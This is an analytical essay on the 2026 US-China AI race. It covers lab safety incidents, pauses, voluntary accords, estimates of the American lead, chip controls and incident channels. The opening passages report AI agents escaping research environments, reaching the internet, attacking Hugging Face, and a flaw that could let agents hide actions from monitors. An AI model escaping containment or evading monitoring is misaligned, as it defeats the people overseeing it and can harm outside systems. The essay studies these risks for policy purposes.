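OpenAI's September escape came after weeks of security work. During the pause that followed, the company had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. Some agents reached the internet, and the teams found previously unknown flaws in software OpenAI used and mistakes in how it had set up some services. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and said it had found no easy way for an agent to get out while hiding from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, another safety group,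 had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

### More accidents or more disclosure

Even if most of these incidents happened in the United States, that wouldn't by itself show that American safety expertise is worthless. American companies are ahead in AI, so they have more models capable of breaking into computer systems, and they also publish more about their failures.

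The number of break-ins that outsiders hear about is

test runs × break-ins per run × share found × share disclosed.

Only the second factor comes close to measuring carelessness. Suppose an experienced laboratory tests its models much more than an inexperienced one:

| | Experienced laboratory | Inexperienced laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Break-ins per million runs | 10 | 50 |
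| Actual break-ins | 10 | 5 |
| Share found and disclosed | 80% | 20% |
| Break-ins that outsiders hear about | 8 | 1 |

With these invented numbers, the inexperienced laboratory is five times as accident-prone, but the other one looks eight times as bad. Anthropic's own count shows how much the number of known incidents depends on searching for them. The company knew of none until it searched about 141,000 records and found three. It then discovered that the search had missed some tests, and found a fourth incident from January. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

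Chinese developers have published much less. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), a column mainly about Chinese AI companies, cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 3.6 percent, about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. Thorbecke thinks this is changing. Tencent has since published an 81-page report that includes outside tests for the most serious risks, and DeepSeek paid an outside group to assess whether one of its models could escape human control.

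The lack of announced pauses in China is also poor evidence that Chinese developers are reckless. A company whose models can't break into anything has less reason to pause training, and one that publishes little may pause without telling anyone.

The most useful evidence for separating carelessness from exposure would be the number of incidents per test run for models of similar ability, after equally thorough searches. The difficulty of the escape also matters, because a model that finds an unknown flaw may get past a careful company's defences, while an open internet connection suggests carelessness. Investigators could also check whether staff had seen warnings, who dismissed them, and whether the company repeated the same kind of mistake after saying it had fixed it.

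Much of this requires outsiders to work inside the companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. A similar exercise at Alibaba or DeepSeek would allow a much fairer comparison than counting news stories.

By these standards, the American companies were partly unlucky and partly careless. They could have avoided the open connection, the incomplete monitoring and the dismissed flags. But the record doesn't show whether they were more or less careless than the Chinese companies.

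### Who has the last word

OpenAI now gives its staff a good deal of power over a single training run. Its monitors alert the safety, security and research teams when they detect a probable violation of a critical security boundary. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity, which is the default a safety researcher would want.

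Bigger decisions, such as whether to train or release a new model, go to executives. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that by November, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would choose profits over safety. The sources are anonymous, and worried employees may be more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so these accounts don't show how common the fear is.

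One proposal is to keep the strongest models inside the companies. This would protect the public from criminals misusing them but do much less to prevent loss of control. According to OpenAI (2026), the unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that the company never meant to release and has since deactivated. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might hold back even when this was costly. Because an unreleased model can still be dangerous, the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would give up a dangerous model that it wanted for its own research.

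Outsiders have only as much influence as the companies allow. Anthropic gave METR wide access to records and staff for an independent investigation of its four cases, initially for eight weeks, which can be extended if both agree. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI first gave METR two days on its premises, then let it return twice when it needed more time. A company with something to hide might not make these concessions, but investigators who need a company's permission to be there can't stop a training run.

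#### The government's position

A government could give safety staff the backing they lack, but President Trump has opposed slowing down because he doesn't want to lose the lead over China. Vice President Vance has said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them. Amodei wants safety to keep pace with AI's abilities, but Kumari (2026) notes in *AI slow down* that Amodei, too, would limit any slowdown to what the American lead allows.

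On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and let an independent committee of the board review the results. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

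The accord may still do some good, because its checks begin during training, before a model reaches the public, and a board committee could side with worried staff against a chief executive. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to have the internal team and the auditor in place by the end of the year and minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. But they only "aim" to have the board committees meet by that date. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

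The administration has been firmer about harm that has already happened. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is investigating several AI companies. Jay Clayton, who heads a new federal task force on AI, said that a developer is responsible if its product hacks a website. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), the task force is considering whether to require reports of such incidents. Liability gives executives a financial reason to listen to their safety staff, but it is much less useful against a disaster so large that nobody could pay the damages or nobody would survive to sue.

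The US government can also stop a model, as it did in June when it had Anthropic's Fable 5 suspended. So its refusal to slow the industry down is a choice, and a different president could choose otherwise. The companies themselves have asked for some of the rules. OpenAI, for example, wants California to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and testing. The head of the Federal Trade Commission suspects that companies may use safety to win rules that keep competitors out. That suspicion is reasonable, though a rule that helps a large company can still be a good one.

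#### What this means for a country

Stopping a dangerous project requires someone to notice the danger and someone with authority to act. The community argument is mostly about noticing. Suppose experts in country A notice 80 percent of dangerous models, and those in country B notice only 40 percent. If executives in both countries act on 90 percent of warnings, A stops 72 percent of dangerous models (0.8 × 0.9) and B stops 36 percent.

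Suppose A's executives feel a rival close behind them and act on only half of the warnings. A then stops 40 percent, only slightly more than B. If they act on 45 percent of the warnings, A loses its advantage, even though its researchers are still twice as good at spotting problems. These numbers are invented, but a race can reduce the benefit of a country's safety expertise even when its experts are as skilled as before.

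Judging by the American record of 2026, executives seem to listen to safety experts, at least for a few weeks at a time and after an embarrassing accident. The longest complete halt to OpenAI's frontier training that year lasted less than a month. It is unclear whether executives would agree if the experts asked for a year, or if the pause affected a model that would put the company permanently ahead. Someone who wants the United States to build advanced AI first because of its safety researchers therefore has a reason to care who can overrule those researchers, and to want laws that make overruling them harder.

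## Whether a lead buys time for safety

If executives ignore warnings because a rival is close behind, a larger lead may make them more willing to listen. Many people who worry about AI safety therefore want the United States to stay well ahead of China. A country with a two-year lead could pause for six months to make its systems safer and still be first.

### Cashing in the lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner made this argument in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, where he wrote that democracies with a healthy lead could "cash in" parts of it to get safety right. He expected the greatest danger during an intelligence explosion, when the leader might delay for six months or move a large share of its computing power from making its systems smarter to aligning them. He thought a leader two years ahead could do this, but one only two months ahead would have no margin and would almost certainly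 race on.

He saw little hope in a safety treaty unless the United States was already well ahead. A government that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also realise that a few months' delay could leave it behind for good, so each side would be tempted to cheat.

Anthropic adds that a close race would make governments reluctant to regulate AI, as well as pressuring companies to skip safety tests. Under Armstrong and colleagues' formula, a leader can also be more careful when its lead is bigger, though a real leader may choose not to be.

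By September 2026, Dario Amodei wanted American companies to start using their lead to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He changed his mind because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

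He proposed that companies give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments also try to coordinate with China. He thought these steps could greatly reduce the danger if they gave developers "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities, and developers spent that time on alignment.

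In a passage Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, an Anthropic co-founder wrote that the American lead over China sets the limit on any slowdown. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he backs much the same controls on chips and copying that Anthropic asked for in May, along with stronger protection against model theft.

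Because American companies also compete with one another, no single company can use the national lead to take more time for safety. This is one reason Amodei wants companies in democracies to coordinate, though he concedes that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government help.

### How big the lead is

Estimates of the lead range from a few months to more than a year, partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has put the gap between open-weight and closed models at about four months. That figure compares ways of releasing a model, not countries. Britain's AI Security Institute put two Chinese models four to seven months behind, but only on cyber tasks.

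Broader comparisons give a slightly longer lead. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that the best Chinese models score about as well on dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Epoch AI finds an average gap of about seven months. The article suggests adding two months to that figure because Epoch AI dates models by their public release, and Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly.

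In May 2026, Anthropic said American models were "at least several months" ahead. The 12 to 24 months in the same paper is the lead Anthropic hopes for, not a measurement.

Test scores also don't measure how widely each country uses AI. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, points out that one country may have the best model for mathematics while the other has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Wider use matters a great deal for the balance of power but less for the safety margin, which depends on how soon the follower could build a system as dangerous as the leader's.

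### Why the gap is not wider

The American advantage in computing power is much larger than the gap in test scores suggests. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP) that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. If models keep improving with computing power as they have in the past, this alone should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. The institute thinks Chinese developers reduce that lead by 6.5 months through *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one.

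Sixteen is four doublings, so in this estimate each doubling of computing power is worth about 3.25 months. At that rate, a tenfold advantage would be worth about 11 months. In 2025, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gave one to two years for the same advantage, so the conversion from computing power to time could be off by a factor of two.

Chips may widen the gap further. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027. If the ratio of American to Chinese laboratories' own computing power also doubled, the American lead would grow by about three months. That ratio will probably grow less, because Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips that they already own, smuggle in or rent.

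In 2024, Aschenbrenner rated China's prospects more highly. He thought China could make adequate chips in large numbers within a few years, and that the harder problem would be building enough power stations, which China does very well. Qian answers that cheap electricity helps a country run less efficient chips but can't replace the advanced chips and memory it lacks. Anthropic's figures so far support Qian.

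#### Copying

ChinaTalk's writer prefers the term *drafting* to distillation, after the cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. A follower can draft by distilling the leader's model, by buying training data for much less a few months after the leader did, or by skipping experiments because it already knows which methods work.

American companies have begun to fight distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering a model's hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent. These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. Resellers in China already offer access to Claude through foreign servers, and some also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Coding is especially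 hard to protect because developers can see what the model does on their machines even when its reasoning is hidden.

The power of distillation is also easy to exaggerate, since it can't reproduce everything a leading model can do. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which found the practice widespread in industry, but many of the users were training smaller, cheaper models for particular jobs. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the gains in Kimi K3.

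In Aschenbrenner's scenario, China steals the weights of an AI system able to do AI research, then overtakes the United States by using it less cautiously. Open release also helps followers, though less than such a theft would. He gave the example of Yi-34B, a Chinese model whose design seemed almost identical to that of Llama 2, which the American company Meta had let anyone download.

#### The new controls

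On 19 November 2026, the United States began to require licences for some foreign data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports Reuters interviews with people familiar with two of these companies. They said Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its foreign computing power. They also said Z.ai had missed its November date for GLM-5.5, partly because distillation had become harder.

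VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who expects that obstacles to distillation will soon slow updates to existing models. The limits on computing power should have a larger effect on *pretraining*, the long first stage that gives a new model its basic abilities. Paul Triolo, a consultant, says the effect will vary by company. Moonshot and Alibaba rely heavily on foreign data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train on its chips. He thinks it will become clear in 2027 whether those chips can sustain long training runs.

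Existing operators have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and officials will judge each request separately, so nobody yet knows how much access Chinese companies will lose.

### What a lead can pay for

A lead of four to seven months is long enough for a two-week pause like OpenAI's in August, but not for the extra year or two that Amodei wants. Two weeks is at most an eighth of a four-month lead, or about 7 percent of a seven-month one. If the United States stood still for a year while China kept going at the same speed, a seven-month lead would become a five-month deficit, and even a 12-month lead would be used up.

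However, China might not keep going at the same speed. Let L be the lead, g the number of months by which a slowdown delays American progress, and f the fraction of that delay that China suffers too because it has less to copy. The lead that remains is

L − g(1 − f).

The table shows how much of the delay China would have to share for the United States to avoid falling behind:

| American lead today | One-year slowdown | Two-year slowdown |
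|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 67% | 83% |
| 7 months | 42% | 71% |
| 12 months | 0% | 50% |
| 24 months | 0% | 0% |

Nobody has measured f, and it depends on how the Americans slow down. ChinaTalk considers a case where American companies hold new models back for an extra six months before release. Chinese developers would get new models to learn from about six months later, so f would be close to 1 and the lead would barely change. The delay would make outsiders safer from misuse. But the American companies would keep building more capable models in private, so researchers would have no more time to work out how to align the next model before it was built.

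Limiting how much computing power American companies use would slow development itself, and China would share less of the delay. The lead might still shrink less than people expect. By the rough conversion above, halving America's computing power would shorten it by about three months. ChinaTalk's writer concludes that the United States could regulate its companies without waiting for an agreement with China. That is plausible for a slowdown of a few months. In a two-year slowdown, however, a country seven months ahead would fall behind unless its rival, without any agreement, lost at least 71 percent of the same progress.

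A pause may also gain much less time for safety than its length suggests. In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, according to a post by Amodei quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that this delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continued. Lifland thinks the model behind this figure slightly underestimates the delay.

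Amodei's other proposal is a waiting period, during which a company may not use a much more capable new model to improve the next one. Lifland expects more from it. Waiting 14 days each time would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Waiting 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months, and would delay the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty. They suggest that a short wait at the right stage can delay automation more than a longer wait at another stage.

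Lifland doubts that even this would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so it would probably require an agreement with China. If negotiations failed, he would have the United States use its lead to develop AI as slowly as it could without losing the race.

### Whether anyone would spend it

A lead doesn't help safety if the leader uses it to get further ahead. Anthropic's six-week delay is a real sacrifice for a company with close competitors, but by Lifland's estimate it used up only about 1 percent of a seven-month national lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is less sure, writing in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the company sometimes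 does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't. Amodei also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, a trade-off Anthropic conceded in 2023.

Governments may find it even harder to decide that they are far enough ahead. Qian asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be before the United States could slow down comfortably, and nobody had a clear answer. When tests show that China is behind, people worry instead about its engineers, electricity or data. Qian finds much of this unconvincing. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, for example, 87 still did in 2025. But better figures won't reassure people if their fear doesn't come from the figures, and "get ahead first" can remain an argument against regulation indefinitely.

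Companies have used that argument for years. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Mark Zuckerberg told senators in 2018 that restricting facial recognition could leave America behind its Chinese competitors. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Someone who reasons this way with a nine-month lead may well reason the same way with an eighteen-month lead.

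Supporters of a lead can reply that it makes caution possible even if it doesn't guarantee it. A country that is level with its rival has no time to spare, however wise its leaders are. Supporters can add that a law could require caution whatever the leaders prefer. Amodei wants a law that would impose waiting periods and let the government block dangerous training, and Congress could pass one while the United States is ahead. Mowshowitz agrees that the country has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

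This is a good reply, but it supports a law more than a bigger lead. If reasonable precautions fit within seven months, the United States can take them now. Seeking a bigger lead first makes sense only for someone who plans a much longer slowdown and can say roughly how long it would last.

### Whether controls make China hurry

Export controls could also make a race more dangerous by frightening the country that is behind. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead may make Beijing think it is running out of time to act, which would give it more reason to launch the kind of preventive attack that Katzke and Futerman fear.

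The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* finds a similar problem in Amodei's plan. It describes a two-player race modeled by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute. In one version, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. According to the column, the follower stops doing this when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but not when it has fewer chips. If the model is right, telling Beijing about accidents like the one at Hugging Face may do more for safety than another round of chip controls.

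Critics also say controls push China to build its own chip industry faster. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, a column in the Hindustan Times, defends the old policy of letting Chinese developers rent American chips abroad, arguing that it drew business away from Chinese chipmakers. Moonshot's reaction to the new rule fits this argument, since the company plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. But it has also looked for more computing power in Europe.

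Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls and still can't make enough good ones. It quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's efforts to make its own. Both sides could be right, since the controls might make China try harder and still leave it short of chips for years. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* says the Chinese expect to need about ten years to catch up in chip production. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, as Anthropic expects, the shortage matters much more than the extra effort. If it arrives in the late 2030s, the controls may have helped create a rival that no longer needs American chips.

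So far, the new controls and the safeguards against distillation seem to have slowed Chinese developers. Nobody has shown that these developers are cutting safety tests to make up for lost time, though outsiders might not notice if they were.

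## Whether China is racing and whether the rivals can cooperate

Most arguments that the United States should race to build advanced AI are based on the assumption that China is racing too. If it is, an American slowdown could let China get ahead. If China is mainly trying to put AI into factories and hospitals, the United States has more time than its officials believe, and American haste may persuade Beijing to race.

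### Who promotes the race story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the two Cambridge researchers who warned in 2018 about talk of an AI race, returned to the subject in a 2026 book chapter, *The most dangerous fiction*. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that some of these actors probably believe the story, while others may be exaggerating the threat.

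In April 2026, he and three co-authors followed this with *When the Chips Are Down*, which traces how technology companies have used the story to get policies they wanted. The evidence comes largely from public material such as newspaper advertisements, industry papers, testimony to Congress and comments on government plans, and one co-author set out much of it in Transformer.

Some AI companies and investors have cited competition with China when asking for government money or looser rules. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead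 on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, including as a reason to relax copyright rules on training data.

Companies also cite China to support opposite policies. Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips out of China so that America stays ahead, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. A politician who accepts that America is racing China still has to choose between these policies.

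Many politicians see AI as an arms race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Senate hearing at which the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China, the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China", and Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". The paper argues that this view has led the United States to sacrifice regulation at home.

All this is good evidence of who benefits from the race story, but weaker evidence that the story is false. A company seeking government money would have the same reason to warn about China whether or not China was racing. American companies also do much of their lobbying in public, so anyone who collects public statements will find a lot of American race talk. *Transformer*'s main funder also paid for some of the groups the article blames for spreading the idea, which counts in the research's favour.

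### What China is trying to do

China clearly wants to lead the world in AI, and its 2017 plan aimed to do so by 2030. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes a broad national effort that combines state industrial policy, big technology companies and a large scientific workforce. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Bank of China announcement of one trillion yuan in investment and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) have all said they want to build AGI.

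Rendall and colleagues cite ChinaTalk's *Is China racing to AGI?* (April 2025) among their sources for the view that China isn't obviously trying to beat America to superintelligence. They cite an NBC News report from October 2025 as a possible exception. It said that Chinese talk of superintelligence was starting and that some Americans had noticed.

Countries with ambitions in AI can compete in two different races. In a race for adoption, they try to use AI widely and sell it abroad, and coming second can still be very profitable. In a race to superintelligence, the first to succeed might dominate everyone else. A government that believed it was in a race to superintelligence would probably concentrate its chips in a few projects and keep its best models secret.

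China's official plans mostly fit the race for adoption. According to Transformer, China's most comprehensive blueprint, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It focuses on using AI across industry, most urgently to boost the economy and deal with demographic problems. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 includes exploring "development paths for general artificial intelligence", but does not commit the country to a particular path. Translation can also mislead, because the Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which could describe very useful office software.

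China's AI funding and use of chips also suggest that it is not racing to build superintelligence first. The government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Chinese companies also give away many of their models, and according to the Trivium China Podcast, roughly 70 percent of derivative models on Hugging Face build on Chinese ones. Open release is a good way to win users around the world, but it would be an odd strategy in a race where the first superintelligence decides everything. Reports that some companies have begun to keep their best models private could therefore be a sign of racing, as could the advice against travel.

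Some leading Chinese scientists doubt the American route to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a Beijing institute for general AI, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, both argue that true AGI must have a body and interact with the physical world. Someone who believes this has less reason to spend heavily on ever larger language models.

It is harder to tell whether China is holding back by choice. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told *Transformer* that betting everything on scale would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If shortage is the main reason, China may start racing once its factories can make enough good chips. If its leaders see AI as something like electricity, they will probably use extra chips much as they use the current ones. Both explanations fit China's current behaviour, so it is a poor guide to what the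 country would do in 2035.

Observers disagree about how to describe the competition. In *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, Rapley (2026) thinks America is running sprints and China a marathon. Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the superpowers. According to a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, the real race to AGI is mostly among American companies.

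If racing means developing AI at a pace set by fear of being overtaken, there is stronger evidence that the United States is racing than that China is. The Trump administration refused to slow down because China wasn't slowing down. Beijing also refused, but according to Rapley, its position is that Americans who fear losing control of their own systems are welcome to slow down.

Even the American government hasn't raced consistently. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American technology, which makes the race one for adoption. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200, although it has since tightened other rules.

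### How belief could start the race

American officials and advisers have given Beijing reasons to think a race is under way. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional commission, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The administration's 2025 plan had "Winning the Race" in its title and global dominance in its first line. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," according to TechRadar's *'New arena for strategic rivalry'*.

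A Chinese official could reasonably conclude from these statements that the United States wants superintelligence to dominate China. Private American doubts about whether AGI is near would do little to reassure the official, who can't see them.

Talk of a race may also weaken the people in China who want more caution. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the American plan came out. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said that the plan's first line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but advocates of regulation in Washington face the same difficulty whenever someone mentions China.

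In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the consultant Paul Triolo argues that believing a rival is ahead could matter more than whether it is. As companies approach AGI, nobody will know exactly how close they are, so a nervous government might attack data centres or, in Beijing's case, move against Taiwan. Triolo also recalls that Dario Amodei, who now wants democracies to stay ahead, warned in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

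In 2025, Triolo thought officials in Beijing knew the American theory of decisive advantage but probably hadn't thought through its implications. If that is still true, an openly declared American crash programme would give them a strong reason to think them through.

However, Americans didn't create China's interest in AI. American fears of losing took hold only after China published its 2017 plan, and China would want the technology for its economy whatever Washington said. But American talk could change what kind of race China thinks it is in.

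### Sharing safety research

Who builds advanced AI first matters less if every likely winner knows how to build it safely. In the earlier example, where country A's risk was 10 percent and country B's was 20 percent, a sprint by A lowered the total risk of catastrophe from 13 to 11 percent.

Suppose A shares its safety research instead, and B's risk falls to 15 percent. The total risk is then 11.5 percent without a sprint. Adding the sprint would lower it to 10.5 percent, a reduction of one percentage point, compared with two when A doesn't share.

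The research may also help B go faster. In this example, B's chance of being first would have to double, from 30 to 60 percent, before the total risk returned to 13 percent (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 15), so the research could help B considerably and still lower the total risk. But the calculation covers only the risk of catastrophe, and a government that also fears living under B's rules would stop sharing much sooner.

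Published research already reaches the rival country, but companies mostly keep their practical knowledge to themselves. To share what they have learned about monitoring agents or finding faulty training tasks, they would have to write it down, and their governments would have to let them send it to a rival.

Some of this knowledge is useful for more than safety. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and perhaps a better weapon. Test results can reveal how capable an unreleased model is, and a detailed test of whether a model can help with biological weapons may contain dangerous information. A description of how to run a test usually reveals less than the results. In November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted Bessent as expecting the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before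 release, by which he seems to have meant something like these descriptions.

### Warning each other about accidents

An incident channel is a direct line on which one government can tell the other that an AI system has done something dangerous. A government can report only the incidents it knows about. In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need to make their major AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably assign technical staff to the job.

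He thinks an obvious trigger would be an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and says anything affecting the control of nuclear weapons should quickly reach both leaders.

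In the first hours, the victim may not know whether it is dealing with an accident or an attack. A message saying "this was our system, and we didn't mean it" would be very useful then. An attacker would say the same thing, so the channel works better if the sender adds details the victim can check, such as which machines the agent has reached and how to shut it out.

Every report of a runaway agent shows the rival that a model was good enough to escape, and perhaps which software flaw it used. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du write in University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) that reporting failures makes everyone safer, but whoever reports them bears the burden and may show attackers where to look. A government could leave out how the company trained the model, since nobody needs to know that to stop a runaway agent.

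Episode notes for the Trivium China Podcast suggest that a major AI incident could change China's policy on open models. Judging by how China handled COVID-19, they suggest, it would restrict access before telling others what had happened, if it told them at all. American companies have been more open about their accidents, but their disclosures have been largely voluntary.

### Scientists and inspectors

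Scientists can talk to each other without a treaty, as long as they are allowed to travel and someone will host them. Triolo took part in a closed-door meeting at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 where China presented its new network of safety organisations. He also sat on a panel with leading developers about how companies could keep working together on safety while governments had no clear policy.

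Politics can make even this difficult. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on a panel with two Chinese scientists in 2026 and called for more international cooperation, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". China's travel advice could also keep some of the best-informed people at home.

University researchers usually can't leak much about unreleased models because they have never used them. They also can't promise what a company will do. Company researchers could make the talks more useful, but they also know far more that a rival would want to learn.

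Verified limits require much more. The two countries would have to agree to limit something they can measure, such as the computing power used to train a model, and let somebody check it. Rendall and colleagues consider it a key question whether such an agreement would be verifiable and whether states would tolerate the monitoring. An inspector who counts chips learns how strong the rival's AI industry is, one who watches a training run may learn how it works, and a country with a complete list of its rival's data centres could use it to choose targets.

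Like sabotage, a limit on chips would only delay advanced AI, however well it was enforced, because better algorithms would eventually get around it. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI could help monitor arms control agreements, but each side would need to be confident that the monitoring system wasn't working for the other. In June 2026, Ferguson saw little sign that the superpowers were heading for an AI arms control agreement.

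### What the governments have done

Shortly before Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, Chinese and American teams discussed AI during trade consultations. Bessent, who had earlier written that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard", led the American side. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive, terms that diplomats use for many conversations.

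After the summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In the American account reported by the Greek outlet InfoCom in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the dialogue would cover risks and benefits, and a separate channel would help to calm serious incidents. The announcement included no date for opening the channel and left unclear which incidents would count and what each side would disclose.

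China emphasized progress in AI, calling dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" to it, as The Express Tribune reported in *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). A country that is behind and short of chips has an obvious interest in discussing AI's benefits as well as its dangers.

In November, before Trump travelled to China for his third meeting of the year with Xi, Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, he also said that neither country should have illusions about their differences over AI.

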